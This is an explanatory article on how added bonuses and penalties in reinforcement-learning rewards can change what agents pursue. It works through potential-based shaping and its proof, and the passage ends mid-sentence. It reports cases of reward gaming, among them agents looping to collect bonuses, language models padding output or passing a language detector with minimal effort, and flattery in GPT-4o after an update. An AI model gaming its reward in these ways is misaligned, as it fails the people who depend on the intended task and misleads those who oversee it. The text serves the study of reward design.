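# When adding bonuses or penalties to a reward changes what an agent pursues

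## What is a corrective bonus, and what would it mean for it to change the goal?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Developers choose the reward and often find faults in it later. A common fix is to add a bonus for missing behaviour or a penalty for unwanted behaviour. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers train large language models (the systems behind chatbots), lists such additions for length, format, style and grammar. Employers do much the same when they add a sales bonus to a wage. The addition may fix the fault and do nothing else, or it may lead the program or the worker to pursue something nobody intended.

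The Chinese company DeepSeek made a repair of this sort in a model that reasons at length before it answers. An earlier model had earned reward for correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and for setting out its reasoning in a required format. It became good at the problems but mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which the reward did not penalize. For the next model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers added a bonus equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. They then trained a smaller model with and without the bonus. The mixing got worse over training without the bonus, while adding it kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The researchers accepted the lower coding scores because people find the consistent output easier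 to read.

### Rewards, returns and policies

The *agent* is the learner or worker whose behaviour someone wants to steer. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, and it takes an *action*. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The *reward* is a single number that follows an action. It can be zero at almost every step. For example, a model rewarded for correct answers gets nothing until its answer is complete.

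Since a good action may bear fruit only much later, the theory judges behaviour by the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts for 8.1, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over chance outcomes. Klassen (2016) gives these textbook definitions in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A policy is optimal only relative to some reward, so it can be optimal and still be foolish if the reward is foolish. More than one policy can be optimal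 for the same reward. For example, if the reward depends only on correct answers, a policy that is always right in English and a policy that is always right in a jumble of two languages are equally good.

Klassen writes the patched reward as R' = R + F and asks when an optimal policy for R' is also optimal for R. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, includes a variant in which a further factor scales F up or down. A constant factor is enough for most purposes:

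R' = R + wF

R is the *base reward*, before anything is added to it. F is the *added term*, and w is its *weight*. A penalty is an added term with a negative value. In DeepSeek's case, R covered correctness and format, F was the share of words in the right language, and w was 1. *Magistral* (2025) describes a coarser version of the same fix, in which the developers added 0.1 if a classifier judged all three parts of an exchange to be in one language, and nothing otherwise. So F was either 0 or 1, and w was 0.1.

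Because a return is a sum, a policy's expected return under R' equals its expected return under R plus w times its expected return under F. Suppose policy A earns 10 under R and nothing under F, while policy B earns 8 under R and 1 under F. Under R', A earns 10 and B earns 8 + w, so B does better once w exceeds 2. If B could collect F ten times, it would do better once w exceeded 0.2. To judge whether a bonus is small, we therefore have to compare w times the total F a policy can collect with what the policy gives up in R, rather than look at w alone.

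*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that too large a weight can displace the primary objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, lists the relative weighting of reward signals among the things that shape a model's behaviour. A small weight can also cause harm. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), researchers tried to make a model reason more briefly by giving correct answers a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3 and testing penalties on the length of wrong answers with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Every penalty led to collapse, defined as very short reasoning together with a lasting fall in accuracy. Even the smallest penalty, with a thirtieth of the bonus's weight, caused collapse by step 800 of training.

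### The same parts in a job

Economists have a parallel vocabulary for work. The *employer* has an aim, such as a shop that does well year after year, and cannot record it directly. Pay therefore depends on a *performance measure*, a recorded quantity such as units produced or test scores. *Base pay* is what the worker receives whatever the measure shows, and the *bonus* is the part that rises with the measure:

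pay = base pay + bonus rate × performance measure

*Effort* is the time and attention the worker puts into the job. For the same pay, the worker would rather put in less effort, so they compare two ways of doing the job by weighing the pay from each against the effort it takes.

The performance measure corresponds to F and the bonus rate to w. R corresponds to whatever already gave the worker a reason to work in one way rather than another before the bonus, such as the hope of promotion, the fear of dismissal, pride in the work, or boredom with parts of it. Base pay does not correspond to R, because it arrives regardless and so cannot favour one way of working over another, except through the risk of losing it. Unlike an AI developer, who can usually read R, an employer adds F to an R that nobody wrote down.

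### Two reasons to add a term

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, point out that reward ordinarily serves two purposes at once. It evaluates behaviour by expressing the designer's preferences, and it guides the agent as it learns or plans. A designer may add a bonus or penalty for either purpose.

A *guiding* term helps the agent find behaviour that the base reward already favours. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives an example. A simulated bird moves about a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer cares only about worms eaten, so the base reward is 1 for each worm. The bird cannot see a worm until it stands on it, and its model of the world doesn't include which corridors it has already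 searched. With the base reward alone, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, about 1/700 of the rate of a bird moving at random. Sorg and colleagues then added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and searched for the best weights. With the bonus, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for a much more capable agent that kept track of where it had looked.

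The best weights were 0.989 for the novelty bonus and 0.147 for food, although the designer had no interest in novelty. A bird that could work out the best policy for that weighted sum would probably neglect some worms to keep doing new things. The bonus helped this bird because it was limited. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a set number of steps ahead. The bonus stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps, enough to reach food from anywhere on the grid. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits does best with the designer's own reward.

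A *corrective* term, by contrast, is added to change which behaviour is optimal, because the base reward is faulty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines this fault precisely. The true reward is what the person really wants, even if nobody can write it down. A reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal under it earns less true reward than the best policy could. The true reward always equals the faulty one plus some correction, so repairing the reward means finding that correction.

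A corrective term is supposed to change the optimal policy, but it should change only what its designer meant to change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their method to limit unintended changes as it learns the correction from people's choices between pairs of the agent's runs. Where the original reward already ranks a pair as the person does, the method pushes the correction towards zero on both runs. Where the original reward ranks them wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward for the rejected run and leaving the preferred run's reward alone. This assumes that a reward that ranks two runs correctly also scores the steps within them correctly. Because that may be false, the method relaxes this pressure on the correction as training proceeds.

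Most corrective terms have no such restraint. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model's reasoning had shrunk to quick guesses, so the researchers added a bonus that grew with response length. The model then filled its responses with repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and accuracy collapsed. The final design rewarded length only when the answer was correct.

A corrective bonus can also fail to produce the behavior it was meant to encourage. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines models that had earned a reward when an automatic detector judged the whole response to be in the target language, much as in Magistral. One of them, which also earned reward from a stronger model that judged its reasoning, often produced text full of English and Chinese words. The researchers think it had learned to include just enough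 of the target language to pass the detector. DeepSeek's word-count reward is harder to earn this way because every word in the wrong language lowers it.

### Three ways for behaviour to change

"The bonus changed the goal" can describe three different events, and each calls for different evidence.

One is a *changed optimum*, where the policy that is best under R' is no longer best under R. In the standard example, an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its destination and learned to ride in circles. For a guiding term, a changed optimum is a defect, though it may be worth accepting with a limited agent like the bird. For a corrective term, it may be a success or a failure, and we can tell which only by comparing it with the designer's aim, because R and R' alone don't settle the question.

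Another is *diverted learning*, in which the optimal policy stays the same but a learner with limited time, memory or skill ends up with a different one. Suppose a robot gets more reward the closer it is to a door behind a wall. The best policy is still to walk round the wall, but a robot that has only learned to reduce the distance may stop in front of it. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) notes this danger for rewards based on distance. Some additions provably preserve the optimal policy, but *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes that learners with and without them behave differently before eventually arriving at the same policy. This difference matters if someone stops the training early.

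*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a small language model trained on arithmetic word problems with a length penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. The accuracy and length figures below come from the paper. The last column is calculated from them by subtraction and omits a further term that kept the model close to its starting point.

| Training step | Correct answers | Mean length (tokens) | Average R' |
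|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The combined reward rose while the model got worse at arithmetic, even though the optimum still required correct answers. A solver that always knew the answer would state it in a few tokens and receive a combined reward of almost 1, and it would also be optimal under the base reward. But this model needed written steps to get the sums right. Dropping those steps was easier to learn than solving the sums without them, so training led the model to short, wrong answers.

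The remaining possibility is *spillover*, where behaviour changes in situations the term never applied to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward used only when a model was playing a "Nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins and gremlins more often without that personality. The formula doesn't predict this, because where F is absent, R' equals R and the optimal behaviour is unchanged. The spillover comes from how the learner generalises across situations.

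When we say here that an agent pursues something, we are describing the behaviour that the reward or pay steers it towards. The agent need not have a goal in any deeper sense. Sorg's bird uses its reward whenever it plans a move, but a language model need not. OpenAI describes training as making highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, which can happen without the model representing the reward at all, let alone wanting it. People do have goals of their own, but a bonus can change what they do all day without changing those goals.

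## How can a small bonus or penalty replace the original goal?

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Instead, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm explain that the program received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. If the goal lies outside such a circle, each lap takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer and then the same distance back, so the program could keep collecting the bonus without ever reaching the goal.

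A loop like this is a *positive reward cycle*, which returns the agent to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Even a tiny gain per lap can add up, because the agent can repeat the loop many times. The usual fix, potential-based shaping, gives the agent a bonus for moving toward a state and subtracts that bonus when the agent moves away.

Ng, Harada and Russell trace several well-known bugs of this sort to added terms that are not potential-based. They also describe a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. Touching the ball is part of playing well, but the robot learned to stay beside it and touch it repeatedly.

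A designer can avoid this and still reward contact with the ball. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, bred a simulated soccer team by having a computer score many programs and recombine the better ones. Over a whole game, a team earned thousandths of a point for getting nearer to the ball, hundredths for kicking it, tenths for keeping it out of its own half, and whole points for scoring goals. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined. The credit for kicking had a fixed maximum per game, so no amount of kicking could be worth as much as a goal.

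The soccer robot in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) earns bonuses for progress when it gets closer to the ball and when the ball gets closer to the goal. It also receives 10 for a goal and a penalty at every step. Moving away from the ball normally reduces its reward, a penalty that the bicycle's reward lacked. The developers switch the progress terms off whenever the robot loses track of the ball, because bad position estimates would otherwise produce undeserved reward. That rule alone could create a new loop, in which the robot loses the ball, backs away without being penalized for the retreat, finds the ball again and earns reward for approaching it. But the robot also receives a penalty that grows during the first half-second without a fresh sighting, so it loses some reward each time it goes through the loop.

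### Four states in a row

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four states in a row, with a goal at the end. Every step gives a reward of -1, except the step from the last state into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus b for each forward step from one state to the next.

Consider the agent when it stands in the last state, next to the goal. It can enter at once and receive 100. Or it can step back, step forward again and then enter, which is worth

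−1 + γ(b − 1) + 100γ²

The step back costs 1, the forward step earns b − 1 one step later, and the 100 arrives two steps late. The detour beats entering at once when

b > 1 + (1 + 100(1 − γ²))/γ

After the detour, the agent is back where it was and faces the same choice. If one detour is worth taking, so is the next, and the agent never enters the goal.

With γ = 0.99, the bonus has to exceed about 4.02 to make the agent shuttle back and forth forever. With γ = 0.999 the limit is about 2.20, and without discounting it is 2, because the forward bonus then only has to make up for the reward lost on two steps. Klassen's example has a bonus of 3 and no discounting, so each trip back and forth gains the agent 1. The same bonus would be harmless at γ = 0.99 but becomes harmful just above γ = 0.995. A developer who raised γ to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted would therefore also cause the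 shuttling, without changing the bonus.

The switch is also sudden. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent starts in the first state. With a bonus of 4.01, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal, which gives a base return of 94.1. With a bonus of 4.03, it is to walk to the last state and shuttle there forever, which gives a base return of −100. The best combined return rises from 106.0 to 106.5, so a developer who watched only that number would see a slight improvement.

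### How small is small enough?

There is a general bound on the damage. Suppose the added term, after weighting, never exceeds ε in size at any step. Over all future steps it can then add or subtract at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

A bonus or penalty of at most ε per step changes a policy's discounted return by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In the worst case, it lowers the best policy's return by that amount and raises another policy's return by the same amount. So if the best policy's return is more than 2ε/(1 − γ) higher than the other's under the base reward, it is still higher under the combined reward. At γ = 0.99, for example, a bonus or penalty of at most 0.1 per step cannot reverse a difference of more than 20.

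In the row of states, entering the goal from the last state earns 100. Never entering costs 1 per step for ever, or 1/(1 − γ) in all. At γ = 0.99 the lead is therefore 200, and the bound guarantees that entering stays best for any bonus below 1. The true limit is about four times as high, as it is for other values of γ near 1:

| γ | The bound guarantees entering if b is below | Shuttling is best if b is above |
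|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| 0.995 | 0.75 | 3.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 2 |

Half of the slack comes from the bound allowing for a term that both penalises the best policy and rewards the rival. This bonus is never negative, and it doesn't affect the score of an agent that enters at once. The other half arises because the shuttling agent collects the bonus only on every second step. A designer who knows such details can use a larger bonus than the bound permits. But even to use the bound, designers need to know by how much the intended policy outscores its rivals, which they seldom know in a realistic task.

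### Bonuses paid once and bonuses paid at every step

Suppose the agent next to the goal can collect the bonus of 4.03 only once, by stepping back and forward again. At γ = 0.99 it still makes the detour, but then it enters the goal, and its base return is 96.0 instead of 100. When it can collect the same bonus on every trip, its base return is −100. In general, the optimal policy under the combined reward gives up no more base return than it gains in bonus. If the agent can collect the bonus only once, that gain is at most the size of the bonus. If it can collect the bonus at every step, the gain can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

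Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found both kinds of bonus in rewards that a language model had written. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task, had it write the code for a reward function, and trained an agent on that reward. They used nine grid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks, and usually repeated the training ten times per task. In the puzzle DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

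One of the reward functions for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, 0.02 per step can add up to 2. Another function gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The bonus for holding the key can add up to 1, four times the bonus for opening the door.

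With no added term, the agent solved this version of DoorKey only 2.3% of the time, so it probably wouldn't have learned the task without the 0.02 bonus either. The agent almost never found the goal, and the bonus gave it a reward that was easier to collect. This looks like diverted learning, whether or not the bonus also changed the optimal policy.

Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its reward function. After a trial run of 500 episodes (attempts at the puzzle), the model received the success rate, the average reward and a diagnosis. For example, the diagnosis included a warning of possible reward hacking if the average reward exceeded 0.5 while the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. The model could revise its function up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes. In one sequence of revisions, it removed the bonus for holding the key, tried several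 bonuses for exploration and later dropped the continuous ones. The success rate rose from 29% in the first trial to 99% after full training. The table gives average success rates over the last 100 episodes for five of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | No added term | Model's first version | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| DoorKey, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
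| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The revised rewards did far better on the large DoorKey grid and on KeyCorridor, but the diagnosis may have contributed little to the improvement. The instructions for revision also listed common mistakes, the first of which was giving a bonus at every step. Success on KeyCorridor was 70.7% with the list alone and 11.5% with neither the list nor the diagnosis. In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave the language model equivalent warnings before it wrote the first version of the reward. Revision then made no statistically reliable difference in any of six tests, which covered three language models and two puzzles.

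On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best with no added term, even compared with human-written rewards. Wang and colleagues also tested a novelty bonus, which shrinks as the agent gets used to a situation. On the small DoorKey grid, the agent always succeeded when this bonus had a weight of 0.01, but succeeded only 14.8% of the time when the weight was 0.1. They did not work out the optimal policies for these rewards, so the losses may reflect a changed optimum or diverted learning. They point out that even a bonus the agent can collect only once can change which route it prefers.

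### Penalties that make inaction best

A penalty can make it best to do nothing. Suppose an agent can attempt a task or stay where it is, which earns 0. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and pays 10. Otherwise the agent crashes and loses P. On average, an attempt is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2P

This falls below 0 once P exceeds 40. If a designer sets the penalty at 50 to prevent crashes, it will also prevent all the successes.

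The limit depends on the agent's skill. Attempts remain worthwhile for any penalty below 190 if the agent succeeds 95% of the time, but a penalty of 1.2 is too much if it succeeds 10% of the time. With a penalty of 20, an attempt is still worth 4 on average to the agent that succeeds 80% of the time. A beginner that succeeds 10% of the time loses an average of 17 per attempt, and attempts aren't worthwhile until it succeeds two times in three. If it stops trying before then, it never acquires the skill it needs to reach that rate.

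Penalising idleness discourages the agent from staying put to avoid a crash. If the penalty is 0.1 per step and the agent stays put forever, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 10, and the crash penalty has to exceed 90 before staying put is best. Similarly, Andre and Teller penalised any soccer player that did not turn and run forward at least once during a game.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores by destroying enemies. They rewarded the agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they survived without firing. Even with the penalty for shooting, larger neural networks mostly learned to fly better, survived much longer and earned more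 points in the original game by passing checkpoints.

### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: the plane, highway traffic, the response to an epidemic, and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored the agents on the intended ones. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

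In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The intended reward favoured short journeys, while the faulty one favoured a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

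In five of the nine cases, agents with larger networks did worse on the intended reward, and in four of those the decline came as a sudden change in behaviour. In the row of states, a change in the bonus or in γ made a different policy optimal, whereas in the traffic simulation the reward stayed the same for every network size. Blocking the ramp was presumably always the better way to raise average speed, but only the larger networks learned to do it. A test on a small agent is therefore weak evidence that the same reward is safe for a larger one.

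Longer training can have a similar effect. In one version of the plane game, the designers gave smooth flight too little weight. Agents at first improved on both the faulty and the intended reward, then got worse on the intended one. In most of the cases, the two rewards were positively correlated even among runs of agents that had learned to exploit the fault.

In four of the nine cases, the reward measured the right things but gave one of them the wrong weight. Only one of these four rewards, which penalised lane changes too little, led larger networks away from the designer's goal. The other five rewards measured something different from what the designer wanted, or measured it in only part of the system, and four of them led larger networks away from the goal. Nine cases that the researchers built themselves cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that giving a well-chosen measure a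 poor weight is safer than choosing a poor measure.

Later work adds only limited evidence of sudden shifts. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, reports that the gap between faulty and intended rewards often appears abruptly, but it cites a 2018 study for this claim. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) says the behaviour in known examples is typically unintended but benign, and lists several proposals for limiting how hard an agent optimises a faulty objective.

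Using a more capable model to write the reward, rather than a more capable agent, may help. Wang and colleagues had three language models write rewards for KeyCorridor from the same full instructions. Agents trained on the first versions of these rewards succeeded 52.1% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 62.7% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84.2% with the more capable Claude Opus 5. Results varied so much between the ten runs for each model that the ranking is uncertain.

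## Which added terms leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Potential-based shaping takes a bonus back when the agent moves away again, which stops a bicycle program from riding in circles. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment or base reward.

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Designers normally choose higher numbers for states closer to success, but the theorem holds for any numbers. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added term is

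F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the name comes from physics. The energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on where it starts and ends, not on the path between. The same is true of the total of F.

### The proof

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With later rewards discounted as usual, the added terms sum to

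[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way, which makes this a *telescoping* sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent carries on forever, the first part shrinks towards zero along with γᵀ, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer gives the final state a potential of 0. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose where it starts.

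The same reasoning applies to each choice along the way. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy, and let Q′(s,a) be the same quantity under the combined reward. From s onwards, the added terms always total −Φ(s), so

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so an action that beats another by 2 under the base reward also beats it by 2 under the combined reward. The optimal policies are therefore the same for both. As Klassen points out, the identity holds for every policy. A policy that falls slightly short of the best return under the combined reward falls short by the same amount under the base reward.

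The weight w doesn't change the optimum either, however large it is, because a potential multiplied by w is still a potential.

### The row of states again

In Klassen's row of four states, where each step costs 1 and entering the goal earns 100, an undiscounted bonus of 3 per forward step made the agent move back and forth forever. If the four states instead have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has a potential of 0, a forward step between the four states still earns 3, but a backward step loses 3. An agent that starts in the first state then gains exactly 9 from the added term by the time it reaches the goal, whatever route it takes.

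The table shows the return from stepping forward or back and then going straight to the goal.

| State | Potential | Forward, base reward | Back, base reward | Forward, combined | Back, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 97 | – | 106 | – |
| 2 | −6 | 98 | 96 | 104 | 102 |
| 3 | −3 | 99 | 97 | 102 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

Stepping forward is better by 2 wherever the agent has a choice, with or without the added term.

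The γ in the formula keeps this balance when the agent discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.99, stepping back from the last state loses 2.97, and stepping forward again earns 3, which is discounted to 2.97 because it arrives one step later.

### Other terms have no such guarantee

If a term is not potential-based, there must be two routes from the same state along which it adds up to different totals. If every route from a state gave the same total, we could use the negative of that total as the potential, and the term would be potential-based.

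Suppose the added term totals 5 on one route and 3 on the other, and the agent must choose between them. If the base reward is 0 for the first route and 1 for the second, the second is best without the added term. With it, the totals are 5 and 4, so the first is best. Therefore, for any term that isn't potential-based, there is some environment and some base reward for which it changes the optimal policy.

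Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works. Designers usually know something, for example that an agent on a grid can't jump from one side to the other, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that even with this sort of knowledge, potential-based terms are often still the only ones that are safe in every environment the designer considers possible. This holds as long as those environments include ones where the agent can choose between any two states that might come next.

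A term that is not potential-based can still be harmless. For example, a fixed bonus of 3 for forward steps does no harm in Klassen's row at γ = 0.99. Ng, Harada and Russell wrote that these terms may mislead "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A designer who knows the environment and the base reward well can make those assumptions and check the term against them. The bound of ε/(1 − γ) in the previous section is one such check.

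### Conditions

The cancellation works only if the added term uses the same γ as the agent. Suppose the designer leaves γ out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts at 0.99. This equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a bonus of 1% of the potential of every state the agent enters. If the agent stays forever in a state with a potential of 10, the discounted total of the extra bonus is 10.

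The potential also has to be zero when an episode ends. Suppose an agent can leave a building by door A, which pays 10, or by door B, which pays 8, and the designer gives the state beyond door B a potential of 5. If all other potentials are 0 and there is no discounting, door B is now worth 13. Setting the potential beyond door B to 0 makes door A best again. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the rule also applies when an episode stops at a time limit.

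Finally, whatever remains after the cancellation must not depend on the agent's choice of action. Φ(s) meets this condition because the agent is already in s when it chooses. Several extensions of the theorem had to meet it another way.

### Potentials that depend on time, actions or history

A potential can change during training, for instance because the designer finds a better estimate of how promising each state is. The term is then γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t), where t and t′ are the times when the agent reaches s and s′. Each state's potential, evaluated when the agent reaches that state, still enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the proof still holds.

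This is harder to guarantee in current training systems because many of them store old steps and learn from them again later, and a bonus computed from an outdated potential may no longer cancel against a new one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training. It examines which guarantees still hold when old steps are reused and when rewards are automatically rescaled. According to the paper, it is unresolved how fast a term can change before learning becomes unstable.

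A designer may also want to recommend particular actions, such as turning left at a junction. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed a potential for this that depends on both state and action. The added term becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). After the cancellation, −Φ(s,a) remains, which depends on the action and so lowers the value of the actions the designer rated highly. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before comparing actions.

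Many exploration bonuses, such as novelty bonuses, depend on the agent's whole history. Forbes and colleagues let the agent collect such a bonus during the episode and take all of it back on the last step. The agent still explores because the bonus comes early and the agent learns only slowly that the bonus adds nothing overall. In DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training. The proof that the best behaviour stays the same requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Novelty bonuses meet this condition, but a bonus for having many options open usually doesn't, because its size depends partly on what the agent will do later.

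A penalty that cancels an earlier bonus has to grow with the delay between them. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of 152 after 500 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes in which the player must explore a great deal before scoring. The final penalty became so large that the agent never scored. Cancelling each bonus after one step worked better, but the agent still scored less than one with an ordinary novelty bonus.

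Forbes, Wang and colleagues then developed a method that changes the bonus only where the bonus would reverse a ranking. The agent estimates the returns from the base reward and from the bonus separately. If an action is worse under the base reward than what the agent currently does in that state, the method lowers the bonus until the action is also worse in total. If the action is at least as good under the base reward, the method raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good in total.

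The resulting terms need not be potential-based. This doesn't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, because the method uses estimates from the actual environment and base reward and isn't guaranteed to be safe with others. It is only as reliable as those estimates, which are poor early in training. A version that phased in the changes gradually did best and scored significantly higher than the ordinary novelty bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 training runs for each).

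### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say "move right or down" than to put a number on every state. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method meant to turn any such advice into a potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the method did not preserve the optimal policy.

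In the 2015 method, the advice is a separate reward, such as 1 for each step to the right or down. As the agent trains, it learns a potential Φ(s,a) whose differences, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), come to match this reward. The method adds these differences to the base reward. They have the form of potential-based shaping, but once the agent has learned Φ, they equal the advice reward, so the agent gets the same bonus as if the advice had been added directly.

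According to the original proof, only the initial value of Φ remains after the cancellation, and the method sets that value to 0. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is true only for the agent's first step. After that, the current value of Φ(s,a) remains, and it depends on the action.

They tested the method on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and bad advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from it. The agent never learned the shortest path to the goal, even with more exploration. It did learn the path when the researchers had it add the current Φ(s,a) back before choosing an action, as in the 2003 method. But with this correction, good advice slowed learning. The potential for a recommended action kept falling during training, so the agent added back less than the potential it had used earlier to compute the bonus, which discouraged the recommended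 action.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES, which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of estimates from the base reward and another from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest value of

estimate from base reward + ξ × estimate from advice

The factor ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent acts on the base reward alone, so bad advice can slow its learning but can't permanently change which behaviour it learns. With PIES, the agent found the best policy on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on a larger grid and when balancing a pole on a cart.

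In these tests the researchers knew how good the advice was, so on the small grid they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice has to guess how quickly to fade it. Fading also assumes that the agent will eventually manage without help. When Forbes and colleagues applied PIES to the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, they faded the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

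### A potential is a first guess

Why can a potential affect learning so much and yet leave the optimum alone? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an answer for learners that keep a table of estimates of Q(s,a). After each step from s to s′ with reward r, such a learner moves its estimate for that state and action part of the way towards what it has just experienced. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, the size of the correction is proportional to

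r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′.

Compare two learners. One receives the potential-based term. The other does not, but starts with every estimate higher by Φ(s). For the first learner, the error is

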